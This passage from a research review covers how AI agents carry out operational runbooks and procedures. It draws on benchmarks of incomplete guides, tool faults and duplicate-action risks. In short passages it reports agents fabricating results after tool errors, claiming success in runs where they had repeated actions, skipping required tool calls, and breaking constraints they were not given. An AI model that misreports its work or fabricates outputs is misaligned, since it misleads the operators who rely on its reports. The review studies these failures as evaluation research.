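Most of these tests used models that are now old, and there is good reason to think stronger ones avoid many of the failures. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, ran four models on nine benchmarks, including the procedure tests SOP-Bench and SOPBench, and changed one part of the agent at a time. Their November 2026 results support different conclusions for the two procedure tests.

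Success on the SOP-Bench tasks depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 58.5% of tasks with the strictest scaffold, which ended the run after a single invalid action. It succeeded in all of them when the scaffold reported errors to the model and allowed up to three recoveries. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, reached 88.6% with that scaffold. Most failures under the strict rule were evidently mistakes that the model could correct once it saw them, and had little to do with specialised knowledge.

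The perfect score is strong evidence that the 2025 averages aren't a lasting limit, but it doesn't show that agents have mastered all of SOP-Bench. The nine benchmarks together supplied only 1,872 tasks, fewer than SOP-Bench has by itself, so the score covers only some of SOP-Bench's tasks.

On SOPBench, the same models still failed often. GPT-5.6-sol passed about 70% of tasks unaided and about 73% at best. The best and worst of the four models were only about ten points apart, compared with 53 on the SOP-Bench tasks. Reporting errors to the models didn't help, because a model can break a rule without causing an error. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that made a payment although a required condition was not met. The payment went through, so the agent had no reason to try again. Short written instructions that included the missing check raised the small Qwen model's pass rate by 13 to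 15 points.

In the same study, scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, differed by 61 points between models. Instructions that an agent had derived from its own experience added almost nothing, but passages retrieved from outside did help. By analogy, a stronger model may already know an industry's standard terms, but it would still need to get the name of a private database from the guide or a source it can search.

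Jin and colleagues found that a trial on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark was enough to choose a model for that benchmark. Choosing this way was more accurate and cheaper than always using the stronger model. A team could run such a trial for a specialised runbook it uses often, but may not have 20 past cases for one it rarely uses.

### Rarely used guides

Shortage of past cases has another effect, because teams correct their guides by seeing them fail. Suppose that an error in a guide affects a tenth of the incidents it covers. If the incidents are independent, the chance that the error shows up at least once in n uses is

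P(error appears) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is only 10% after one use, 65% after ten and about 96% after thirty. In the Microsoft data described earlier, engineers used more than half of the active guides just once in four months. Errors in such guides could remain for years.

Schabert and Peters measured the effect of correcting procedures by rewriting those in SOP-Bench and testing DeepSeek V3.2 on twelve of them before and after. Its success rate rose from 61% to 83%, although about four points of the gain came from runs that skipped most of the required tool calls. The improvement came from naming the exact tool for each step, stating thresholds and covering unusual cases. Adding words such as "must" and "should" had little effect by itself.

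Several of the faults were found by looking at failed runs. In the customer service procedure, the order of two steps led agents to escalate a problem before checking whether it was already resolved. This appeared as a 14-point deficit in trial runs where agents received one step at a time, and reordering the steps reduced the deficit to four points. Nobody would have seen the pattern without a collection of test cases.

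A team with too few real incidents could generate simulated ones, as SOP-Bench does. These would expose unclear wording and impossible branches, but would be less likely to expose a problem the team had never imagined. The work of building the mock tools is also hard to justify for a guide that engineers use once a year.

StepFly's test, SOP-Bench, SOPBench and SOP-Maze don't compare common procedures with rare ones of equal difficulty. Mao and colleagues tested StepFly only on frequently used guides. SOP-Bench doesn't sample by frequency, and SOPBench generates its cases from combinations of rules. SOP-Maze uses the 23 largest groups of requests in the company's records, so it contains no rare scenarios.

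SOP-Maze shows that a common procedure can be hard, since the best model answered a third of the benchmark's tasks correctly. But Wang and colleagues chose inputs that the company's staff recognised as trouble spots, so that score isn't the success rate a user would see on ordinary requests.

A fair comparison would also require a definition of equal difficulty. An evaluator could match common and rare guides for length, branching, tools and clarity, and see whether agents still do worse on the rare ones. But if rare guides are less clear because nobody has corrected them, matching for clarity removes one of the main ways rarity could lower success. A company deciding whether to automate its rare guides needs the result for the guides as they stand, without matching, while a researcher who wants to know why agents fail needs both the matched and unmatched results.

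### Incidents that no guide fits

Most of the incidents Jiang and colleagues studied at Microsoft had no guide on record, so an agent handling one has to plan the investigation itself.

In an early study from 2024, Roy and colleagues gave a ReAct agent the title and description of past incidents at Microsoft. The agent could search historical records but couldn't query the affected services. It was about as good at finding root causes as strong existing methods and made far fewer factual errors. Adding engineers' discussions of earlier incidents did not significantly improve its results. In a separate case study, the researchers connected the agent to one team's own diagnostic tools.

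They explain why a fuller test was impractical. Engineers don't record every step of an investigation, so nobody can reconstruct all the data that a past diagnosis required. A realistic test would also need data for reasonable queries that the original engineer never made. Diagnostic tools also vary between teams, so an environment built for one may be of little use to another.

Live test systems avoid the first two problems because the agent can query a running service. Their results suggest that diagnosis without a guide is still difficult and, as Clark and colleagues' test showed, depends heavily on the kind of fault. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on newer agent tests, reports scores apparently from ITBench-AA, a test of IT operations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 46.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.8%, while the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.6%.

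StepFly's 94% and the 46.7% result come from tests with different incidents, models and scoring rules, so the difference between them does not measure the value of a guide. To measure that, an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the same incidents with and without the guide.

*SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao) tested models on supply-chain work, which involves long sequences of tool calls and specialised procedures. The agent that called tools most reliably wrote its own procedure instead of receiving one. If that result holds for incidents, a missing guide would hinder a capable agent less than the scores above suggest.

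Zhao and colleagues hold that tests with planted faults show how agents compare with one another, but not how they behave when services fail naturally. That matters here, since an incident may lack a guide because nobody foresaw it.

An agent may also receive a guide that matches the symptoms but not the cause. For example, an availability drop caused by an expired certificate would match the symptoms in the Microsoft guide described earlier, but none of its three explanations. The agent should then call an engineer, but a chance correlation with the upstream service could lead it to transfer the ticket instead. StepFly's test always started with the matching guide, so it didn't measure how often an agent would notice that it had the wrong one.

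## What happens when the written procedure is incomplete, ambiguous or out of date?

An agent can fail even with the right guide if the guide is badly written. StepFly faced little of this difficulty in its test because engineers had revised all fifteen guides beforehand. ReAct and TaskWeaver also used the revised guides, which made the comparison fair but meant the test produced no results for the original text.

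### Defects in Microsoft's guides

Mao and colleagues examined the original text of the 92 guides in their wider study. Two researchers and two engineers first practised on ten guides. For each guide, two of the four then independently labelled the text line by line, paired as one researcher and one engineer where possible. They sorted the defects into five kinds. The examples here illustrate each kind.

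| Kind of defect | Share of defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 37.4% | "Check that the service looks healthy", with no measure of health |
| Database instructions | 27.2% | A query without the name of the database to run it on |
| Data flow | 20.4% | A step that needs a server's name, which no earlier step provides |
| Presentation | 9.9% | An end point that looks like an ordinary step |
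| Control flow | 5.1% | A check with no next step if the answer is no |

To see how far the annotators agreed, the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Overall kappa was 0.78, which corresponds to agreement in 89% of cases if chance alone would produce agreement in half of them. Kappa was highest for database instructions (0.85), where a syntax error is a matter of fact. It was lowest for clarity (0.72), because an instruction that one reader finds vague may be plain to another. Clarity is therefore the least certain category as well as the largest.

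The shares are based on the number of defects, not the harm they do. Control-flow defects make up 5.1% of the total but could do a disproportionate amount of harm, because a wrong next step can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion, while untidy formatting may have no effect. The 92 guides were also in frequent use, so rarely used guides may well have more defects.

Mao and colleagues built TSG Mentor, a tool that uses a language model to reformat a guide and flag its defects. They tested it on the labelled guides and counted a flag as correct if it named the right kind of defect within five lines of the right place. The tool found 78% of the defects, and 85% of its flags were correct. For every 100 defects, it would miss 22 and raise about 14 false alarms. These figures cover only finding defects. To fix one, an engineer often has to supply a fact that isn't in the guide, such as the name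 of the missing database.

### How much a gap costs an agent

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ambiguous and incomplete instructions. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 general computer tasks, such as setting access rights to a folder. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (facts such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four scaffolds, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

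| Version of the task | Finished the work (%) | Obeyed the constraints (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The 0% in the last row is largely a result of scoring agents against rules they had never received. The 77.5% beside it is more informative, because it shows that agents finished the work as often without the constraints as with them. A user could not have told from the finished work that the rules had been broken. A runbook that omits a warning against restarting a database during a backup could fail in the same way.

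These drops are probably larger than ordinary runbook defects would cause. Huang and colleagues removed information that each task depended on and supplied distracting tools that made wrong guesses easy. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask one also failed unless it could finish without a reply.

GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest success rates of the five models on complete tasks, but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last on complete tasks and first when the goal was missing. The order of the models therefore depended on how complete the instructions were, which is another reason to doubt that StepFly would keep its lead over its rivals on the original guides.

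### What procedures leave to common knowledge

Some gaps are deliberate. People keep procedures short so that their colleagues will read them, and leave out what those colleagues already know. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Japan, gives the example of a procedure for approving an employee's purchase. The first step is to confirm that the expense is under $250. The procedure doesn't apply if the expense is over $250, and it doesn't cover an expense of exactly $250. The next step is to ask the manager of the purchasing department for approval, but there are no instructions for finding or contacting this person.

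A developer can add such details to the instructions that a language model generates from the procedure. But if the company raises the limit to $300 and has the model regenerate the instructions, the developer's additions disappear and somebody has to add them again.

Nakayama and colleagues propose keeping the additions in a separate store of contextual knowledge. A model compares the instructions before and after the developer's edits and extracts what changed. Clarifications, exceptions and business rules go into the procedure, while technical details, such as the address of the approval system, stay in the store. The model then generates new instructions from both. In the expense example, the procedure grew from 21 lines to 72, and the procedure and store together came to about 446.

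The main result is that the rate of "functional equivalence" between the regenerated instructions and the developer's version rose from 12% to 58%, over 24 trials on eight workflows. A language model judged whether the two sets of instructions would do the same job. No agent processed an expense, so the rate doesn't measure task success. The rise also comes from a change in the judging. The model made a plain comparison for the 12% figure, but for the 58% figure it also had the contextual knowledge and a report classifying the details. With the contextual knowledge but not the report, it accepted 29%, or about seven trials out of 24, compared with three for the plain comparison.

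The fuller results cover only three workflows, in which eight of nine trials were equivalent to the developer's version. An equivalent result can still be wrong, because the developer's version may contain mistakes. In the expense example, the procedure specifies the manager of the purchasing department, but both the model's first draft and the developer's revision refer to the employee's direct approver. If the regenerated instructions repeated this mistake, they would still count as a match.

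Nakayama and colleagues also revised the procedures in three ways, and report that the existing store already covered 79.5% of the new gaps. This is the most important result for maintenance because it suggests that many of the same questions come up after every revision. However, the figure appears only in the abstract, which doesn't give the number of gaps. The workflows come mostly from sample procedures on the job site Indeed, and a developer supplied the missing details, so the study doesn't show whether the method could capture what experienced staff at a real company know.

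The store can also go out of date. If the company replaces its approval system, the stored address will be wrong. Nakayama and colleagues did not test a way to detect this.

### Procedures that fall behind their systems

A procedure can become wrong without anyone editing it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable instructions known as agent skills, attributes this to causes such as changes in software interfaces, tools, data formats and surrounding workflows. It found that current systems mostly have no way to detect such drift in advance.

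Some drift is easy to notice. If a team renames a column in its log database, a query with the old name returns an error. But suppose a guide lists response times above 200 milliseconds as abnormal, and the team later moves the service to cheaper, slower storage. The query for response times still works, but an agent following the guide now finds a fault in a healthy service.

Complaints about Microsoft's guides suggest that the guides often become outdated. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites an internal study in which 32% of complaints concerned missing information, 13% broken links and 11% incorrect instructions. A broken link usually worked when it was added. An incorrect instruction may also have been right at first, though it could have been wrong from the start.

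*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) measured how much instructions for using 57 public software projects went out of date after 105 official releases. For each one, language models wrote instructions from the project as it was before the release, and an expert corrected them. Every release made some of its instructions obsolete, with a median of 92 outdated lines. The researchers chose which releases to include, so this may not be true of all software releases.

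Six leading agents then tried to update the instructions, with the full list of code changes in front of them. The score was

F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

where G is the set of outdated lines and R is the set of lines that the agent removed or changed. An agent that changed 100 lines, including 60 of 92 outdated ones, would score 120/192, or 62.5%. The six agents' averages ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. Some runs missed whole files that needed changes, while others edited too freely and altered lines that were still correct. Runbook maintainers often have a harder job, because a supplier may change its system without publishing a list of changes.

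*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a tool that records the assumptions a set of instructions depends on and checks whether they still hold. When the tool identified the broken assumption, the success rate for repairing the instructions in a single round rose from 10% to 78%.

Outdated instructions can be worse than none. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) had agents carry out 180 tasks on GitLab, a website for storing and reviewing code. The agents saved what they learnt on version 15 and reused it on version 18. One existing method, AWM, succeeded in 48.9% of the tasks on version 18 when it started fresh, but only 34.4% when it used workflows saved from version 15. For another, ReasoningBank, the rates were 50.0% and 38.9%. Every method that started fresh did better on version 18 than on version 15, so the drop wasn't because the newer version was harder.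 The saved notes often referred to buttons and page layouts that had changed.

The researchers' own system avoided the drop, scoring 61.1% fresh and 61.7% with old workflows. It checks the state of the page before and after each step. If a saved piece of code no longer fits, the agent uses a written description of the step, and if that fails too, a statement of the step's purpose. Agents wrote these workflows for themselves, so the size of the effect may differ for runbooks written by people. But the remedy would suit those runbooks too, because a step that includes its purpose ("find out which release caused the errors") gives an agent something to work from when the exact command stops working.

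StepFly's 94% was measured on freshly revised guides. The rate could fall as the services change and the guides go out of date, and a test on newly revised guides can't detect that.

### Generating guides from past incidents

Software might write guides if people can't keep them complete and current. FixItFlow, which Unnikrishnan and colleagues built at Microsoft, writes them from records of past incidents. It selects resolved incidents with at least six comments from engineers, removes automated messages and duplicates, and summarises what the engineers did. It then groups similar incidents and writes a guide with sections on symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation.

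Language models sometimes invent plausible commands, which could be dangerous in a runbook. FixItFlow therefore instructs the model to copy every command character by character from an engineer's comment. If an engineer wrote only that they had restarted a service, the guide includes the restart with a note that the command is missing. This rule guards against invented commands, but it doesn't fill in what engineers left out. It also doesn't catch outdated commands, so one copied exactly from last year's incident may no longer work.

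The evaluation was a survey of 26 engineers, who rated the generated guides.

| Question | Positive answers |
|---|---|
| Is the guide clear? | 61.5% |
| Do the steps follow logically? | 42.3% |
| Is it factually accurate? | 42.3% |
| Is it complete? | 23.1% |
| Are you satisfied with it? | 19.2% |

The engineers were more positive about the guides' readability than about their trustworthiness. Thirteen of them also said whether they would adopt the new guide after minor edits. Few would, though the published table is inconsistent. It gives 0% positive answers but a mean of 0.23, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. That mean equals 3/13, so probably three of the thirteen answered yes to a yes-or-no question, and the percentage was calculated in a way that didn't suit yes-or-no answers.

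Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report that engineers resolved incidents with a linked guide 2.3 times faster than those without one, but this isn't evidence that the generated guides save time.

Microsoft has since described a related generator that is meant to update guides as new incidents occur. Genkin (2026), in *Introducing TSGen*, reports that teams accepted and published dozens of the generator's guides. This is more encouraging than the survey, but Genkin gives no success rates. At Amazon, D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe an agent that suggests edits to a runbook after each incident.

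All these methods learn from incidents, so they are of little help with a guide that engineers use once a year. The published evaluations of FixItFlow and TSGen also don't report how well an agent performs with the generated guides. A guide that engineers find clear may still lack details that an agent needs, such as a database name.

### Does rewriting belong in the test?

Defenders of StepFly's test could reply that rewriting the guides is part of the product. Improving them is the first of the three stages in Mao and colleagues' method, and a company that adopted the method would presumably improve its own guides too. Companies also clean up their data before installing other kinds of software, and a test of that software can be fair even if it includes the cleanup.

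This is a good reply, but it means the 94% success rate describes an agent together with experienced engineers who revise its guides. Anyone who wants the same result needs both. The test should report the hours spent on each guide and how much the engineers already knew about the service. If a revision took four hours, fifteen guides would need 60 hours. A tenth of Microsoft's 50,000 guides would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one engineer. Some of that work would have to be repeated as the guides drifted out of date.

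Some guides will also go unrevised. A team may have lost the only person who understood a procedure, or may decide that a rarely used guide isn't worth revising. An agent that starts automatically when an incident arrives could still be given one of these guides. Unless the company restricts the agent to revised guides, the test needs to include some unrevised ones.

The people who revise the guides shouldn't know which incidents the test will use. Otherwise they may clarify just the points those incidents depend on, even without meaning to.

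### Running the same incidents with both texts

The direct way to measure the effect of rewriting a guide is to run the same agent on the same incidents with the original guide and again with the revised one, keeping the model, tools and time limit the same. For StepFly, the evaluators would also have to extract a separate graph and set of query plugins from each version. Otherwise the agent would read the original guide but follow a graph built from the revision.

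Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a comparison of this kind on OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop software tasks. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's success rate from 57.6% to 68.1%, Kimi 2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%. The benefit of rewriting evidently depends on the model, so a team would need to repeat the comparison when it changes models. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers used the scoring program to decide what to clarify.

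The closest precedent for written procedures is Schabert and Peters's revision of SOP-Bench, which raised one model's success rate from 61% to 83%. But some of SOP-Bench's flaws were deliberate, so the defects in a company's own guides could have a larger or smaller effect.

StepFly's scoring required runs to match the sequence of steps that an expert recorded, but an ambiguous guide may allow several reasonable sequences. The evaluators should therefore have experts decide, before any runs, which conclusions and sequences are acceptable for each incident, and should apply the same standard to both texts.

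Let b be the number of incidents that the agent handles correctly only with the revised guide, and c the number that it handles correctly only with the original. With n incidents, the effect of rewriting is (b − c)/n. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used, checks whether the difference could be due to chance:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that the agent succeeds in 75 of 80 incidents with the revised guides and 60 with the originals. It succeeds in 18 incidents only with the revised guides (b) and in 3 only with the originals (c). Rewriting then adds almost 19 percentage points, and χ² is 10.7, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. The three incidents in c are also worth checking, because an engineer who replaced a vague phrase with a number may have chosen the wrong one.

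McNemar's test doesn't account for the grouping of incidents by guide. It is safer to calculate the difference for each guide and then average those differences. If they had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about ±14 points with fifteen guides and ±6.5 points with sixty.

Two more runs could use the same incidents. In one, the agent would use guides revised by TSG Mentor alone, to show how much of the benefit requires an engineer's time. In the other, it would use an old version of each guide, where the team has kept one, on recent incidents. If the agent did worse with a two-year-old guide than with the current one, the difference would show how much the team gains by keeping that guide up to date.

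## What happens when an external system fails?

A runbook can be complete and up to date and still fail because a system it relies on is down. StepFly's test provides little evidence about this because Mao and colleagues kept only guides that use common data sources. Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which evaluators make a tool fail or return bad data and observe how the agent responds.

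### Kinds of failure

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classify failures by form and duration in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. The table lists the six forms and each one's share of the faults they used for testing. The examples show what each form might look like in a runbook.

| Form | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The deployment platform returns "access denied" | 71.2% |
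| Incorrect content | A log query returns another service's figures | 13.7% |
| No reply | A supplier's status page never responds | 8.2% |
| Malformed content | A field that should hold a number holds text | 4.0% |
| Delay | A reply takes 30 seconds instead of two | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | One character in a server's name is wrong | 1.4% |

A permanent failure recurs on every call until somebody fixes the cause, such as an expired password. A transient failure, such as a dropped connection, goes away by itself. An intermittent failure comes and goes, for example when one of several servers sharing the work is faulty.

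An agent usually can't tell from a single failed call how long the failure will last, though the error code sometimes helps. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) uses three codes that GitLab documents: 429 for too many requests, 503 for temporary overload and 403 for lack of permission. Waiting may clear a 429 or a 503, but a 403 will normally persist until somebody grants access.

### How small failure rates add up

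If a procedure requires n calls and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. For a procedure with nine calls, this is about 91% if each call succeeds 99% of the time, and about 63% if each succeeds 95% of the time.

StepFly's guides also average nine steps. If every run needed nine such calls and one failed call ended the run, StepFly's 94% would fall to about 86% with calls that are 99% reliable, and to about 59% with calls that are 95% reliable. This assumes that the call failures are independent of the agent's own mistakes.

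Real calls often fail together, which makes the result less severe. If all nine calls go to one system that is up throughout 95% of runs and down throughout the rest, all nine succeed in 95% of runs.

Retries also help, but only with failures that pass. Let f be the failure rate of a call and q the share of failures that outlast any retry. With one retry, the chance that a call succeeds is

1 − f[q + (1 − q)f]

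For nine independent calls with a failure rate of 5%, this gives the following chances that all of them succeed.

| Share of failures that outlast retries | No retry | One retry | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| Half | 63% | 79% | 80% |
| All | 63% | 63% | 63% |

When an external system fails, retrying once gives nearly all the benefit that retrying can. The proportion of failures that are lasting matters much more than the number of retries, so a supplier's overall reliability isn't enough to predict how an agent will do.

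### When a retry helps

The right response depends on why the system failed. The table draws on the recovery rules in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) and *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026).

| Failure | Does a retry help? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Brief overload | Usually | Pause, then retry |
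| Too many requests | Only after the stated wait | Wait, then retry |
| Renamed field in the tool's interface | No | Correct the request |
| Out-of-date search results | No | Fetch fresh data |
| Long outage | No | Use another source, or stop and report it |
| No reply to a request that changes something | It may do harm | Find out whether the change happened |

Babu and Agrawal tested whether choosing a remedy to suit the failure works better than always retrying. They planted faults in 100 tasks and limited the number of recovery attempts. With only one attempt, the system that matched remedies to failures succeeded in 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for one that only retried and 88.2% for one that replanned the whole task. In the main test, the success rates were 98.8%, 94.5% and 93.8% respectively. Choosing the right remedy evidently matters most when few attempts are possible, as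 when a service is down and customers are waiting. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the tools behaved in fixed ways and the study used live models only in a smaller follow-up test.

### ReliabilityBench

Aayush Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The test varies three things at once, and its main measure is

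R(k, ε, λ)

The experiments measured the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task when the instructions are reworded to degree ε and tools fail at level λ. They used two runs per task, three levels of rewording, and fault levels of 0 and 0.2. A program checked the final state of each task, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed reservation.

The 1,280 runs covered two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs. One was ReAct. The other, Reflexion, adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. Separate runs with one kind of fault at a time gave these results:

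| Faults injected | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies only | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Mixed | 77 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 | 93.75% |

The agents handled timeouts almost perfectly. They did worst with rate limits, which led some to abandon the task instead of waiting. However, the best and worst results differ by only four runs, so the order could be due to chance. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, but this difference could also be due to chance.

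The high success rates also include many runs with no faults. At level 0.2, each call had about a 17.5% chance of failing, and scheduling tasks needed only 2.1 calls on average, so about two thirds of the scheduling runs would have had no faults.

*ReliabilityBench* advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on an ordinary test. Its own results don't support so large a drop. Gemini's reliability fell from about 97% to 84% when the test combined reworded instructions with faults, and to about 88% with rewording alone.

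### MCP-Injector

Iannillo and colleagues found a much larger effect. They built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can block, delay or alter what passes between them. It works with any tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

To choose the faults, the researchers collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads, which GPT-4o sorted by the form and duration of any failure described. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads by hand. About three quarters of the 57,240 threads described no failure, and 13,824 gave both the form and the duration of one. MCP-Injector samples faults in the proportions found in those 13,824 threads.

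The experiment ran every combination of two models, three agent frameworks, 25 tasks and three conditions three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The frameworks were LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and a design that plans several tool calls in each round. In one condition the agent connected to its tools directly, and in another the injector passed everything through unchanged. Only the third condition, with 450 runs, included faults.

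A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10. The average task score fell 60%, from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Scores fell 97% on a task that needed live data about video games but only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory.

A run counted as complete if it ended within the time and step limits without crashing, regardless of the quality of its answer. About 93% of the faulted runs were complete, so a team that monitored only whether its agents finished would have missed most of the damage.

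The way MCP-Injector applied permanent faults explains much of the drop. It drew a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool, so most of the faulted runs had no working tool throughout. Many agents couldn't get the data they needed, and the best response was often to stop and report the problem, but the scoring didn't reward this. In one run, the agent explained that the map search was unavailable and suggested another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. In another, the agent scored 9.3 for doing the conversions without calling any tools.

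The low average therefore combines bad responses with sensible ones. Records of the agents' behaviour are more informative about recovery. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the larger model never identified a fault as permanent. It often attributed the failure to a formatting mistake in its request and tried a slight variation. Across all conditions with faults, 38 runs included at least three consecutive calls to the same failing tool, and one included twelve. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent a result even when they receive an error message.

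The larger model was no better at coping with faults. It completed 91.1% of its faulted runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 9.3 points, so the true completion rates may be equal. The larger model also completed slightly fewer runs without faults, which accounts for about half of the gap. When it completed a faulted run, its answers scored a little higher than the smaller model's (3.68 against 3.26).

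The framework may matter more than model size. LangChain agents completed 95–97% of their runs with faults, and their scores fell less than those of agents built on OpenAI's kit, which completed 88–95%. But agents in the planning framework made several times as many tool calls as the others and so encountered more faults, which makes it hard to compare the frameworks fairly.

These results are a limited guide to runbooks because the faults reflect what people report on GitHub, not how often tools fail in operation. People rarely report a connection that drops for two seconds, so it isn't surprising that 91.3% of the faults were permanent and only 0.75% transient. The imbalance was even greater in the runs, where only nine of 1,905 faults were transient or intermittent. Both models also belong to one older family, so the finding about size may not apply to current models.

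Agents coped well with faults in *ReliabilityBench* but badly in MCP-Injector. The models and tasks differed, but the duration of the faults probably explains most of the difference in results. Most failures in *ReliabilityBench* affected one call, and many disappeared on a retry, while those in MCP-Injector usually affected everything and never cleared. A company would need to know which kind of failure its suppliers tend to have.

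### Repeating an action whose outcome is unknown

Repeating a query wastes time at worst, but repeating an action can do harm. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank's reply arrives. The agent sees the same timeout whether the bank never received the request, is still processing it, or has already paid.

The usual protection against duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. A service that supports these keys carries out a request with a given key only once and answers any repeat with the original result. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) sets out how many times an action takes effect under each choice, where the correct number is one.

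| The agent's choice | The request never ran | It is still running | It ran, but the result isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They conclude that a retry is justified only when the original key still protects the action or there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect. A search that finds no payment isn't proof, because the payment may appear a minute later.

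Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that a check can also pass a step that is incomplete. If a system fails halfway through recording an invoice, the record may exist without the amount. An agent that only checks whether the record exists will wrongly move on. The check has to cover every intended effect of the step, so someone who knows the procedure has to specify those effects.

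Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested different safeguards by replaying 96 recorded model responses containing requests to add an alert, update a ticket or change the state of a case. Xu interrupted the actions in ten ways, such as crashing the program just after the change, and kept an independent record of what actually happened.

Of 200 such interrupted or repeated actions, simple setups carried out 117 more than once, while the full set of safeguards prevented every repeat. In a follow-up test with lost or late replies, the simple setups repeated every alert and ticket update but no changes to a case's state. The system accepted a state change only if the case was still in the expected earlier state, so it rejected the second attempt. A runbook's author can sometimes get the same protection by writing "set the number of servers to five" instead of "add one server".

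Preventing repeats doesn't settle whether the action happened. When Xu switched off the part of the system that checks with the target after a crash, there were still no repeated actions, but all 100 outcomes remained unknown. The bank hasn't paid twice, but the engineer doesn't know whether it has paid at all. In Xu's system, safe recovery takes four steps:

1. Save a record of the intended action before sending the request, so that a crash can't erase it.
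2. Attach a key that stays the same on every attempt and that the target checks.
3. After a failure, ask the target whether the action took effect.
4. If neither the saved record nor the target can settle the question, mark the action as unresolved.

These safeguards slowed the system down, and the full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so faults in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The lower speed may hardly matter for a nine-step runbook, but someone still has to deal with the unresolved actions. The experiment covered only 24 cases on a single machine. Because the model's responses were recorded beforehand, the experiment tested the surrounding software and not the model's judgement.

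### Why a better model can't always solve this

Li tested the judgement of nine recent models in 25,930 runs. The tasks used six simulated services for work such as billing customers and deploying software. The instructions were to make sure every action happened exactly once.

When a request had taken effect but the reply was lost, the leading models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. But when the request was still on its way, the leading models repeated it in 56% of runs. They checked, found no sign of the request and sent it again before the original arrived.

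Li proves that checking can't solve this problem in general. Suppose a request times out and the service doesn't support keys. The request may be lost for good, or it may take effect after a long delay. Until a delayed request takes effect and becomes visible, every check gives the same result as if the request were lost. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must at some point send it again. If the delay is long enough, the agent will therefore also resend a request that was only delayed, and the action will happen twice. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long, or if it leaves the job unfinished and asks for help.

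When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used the keys in 98% of runs, and the rate of repeated actions fell from 28% to 4%. By contrast, software that automatically retried failed calls cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents also reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action, so a team can't rely on their reports to find duplicates.

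In a runbook, the supplier's interface can therefore matter more than the choice of agent. An agent's high success rate on steps that only read data is weak evidence that it will succeed at a step that makes a payment through an interface without keys.

### Results for newer models

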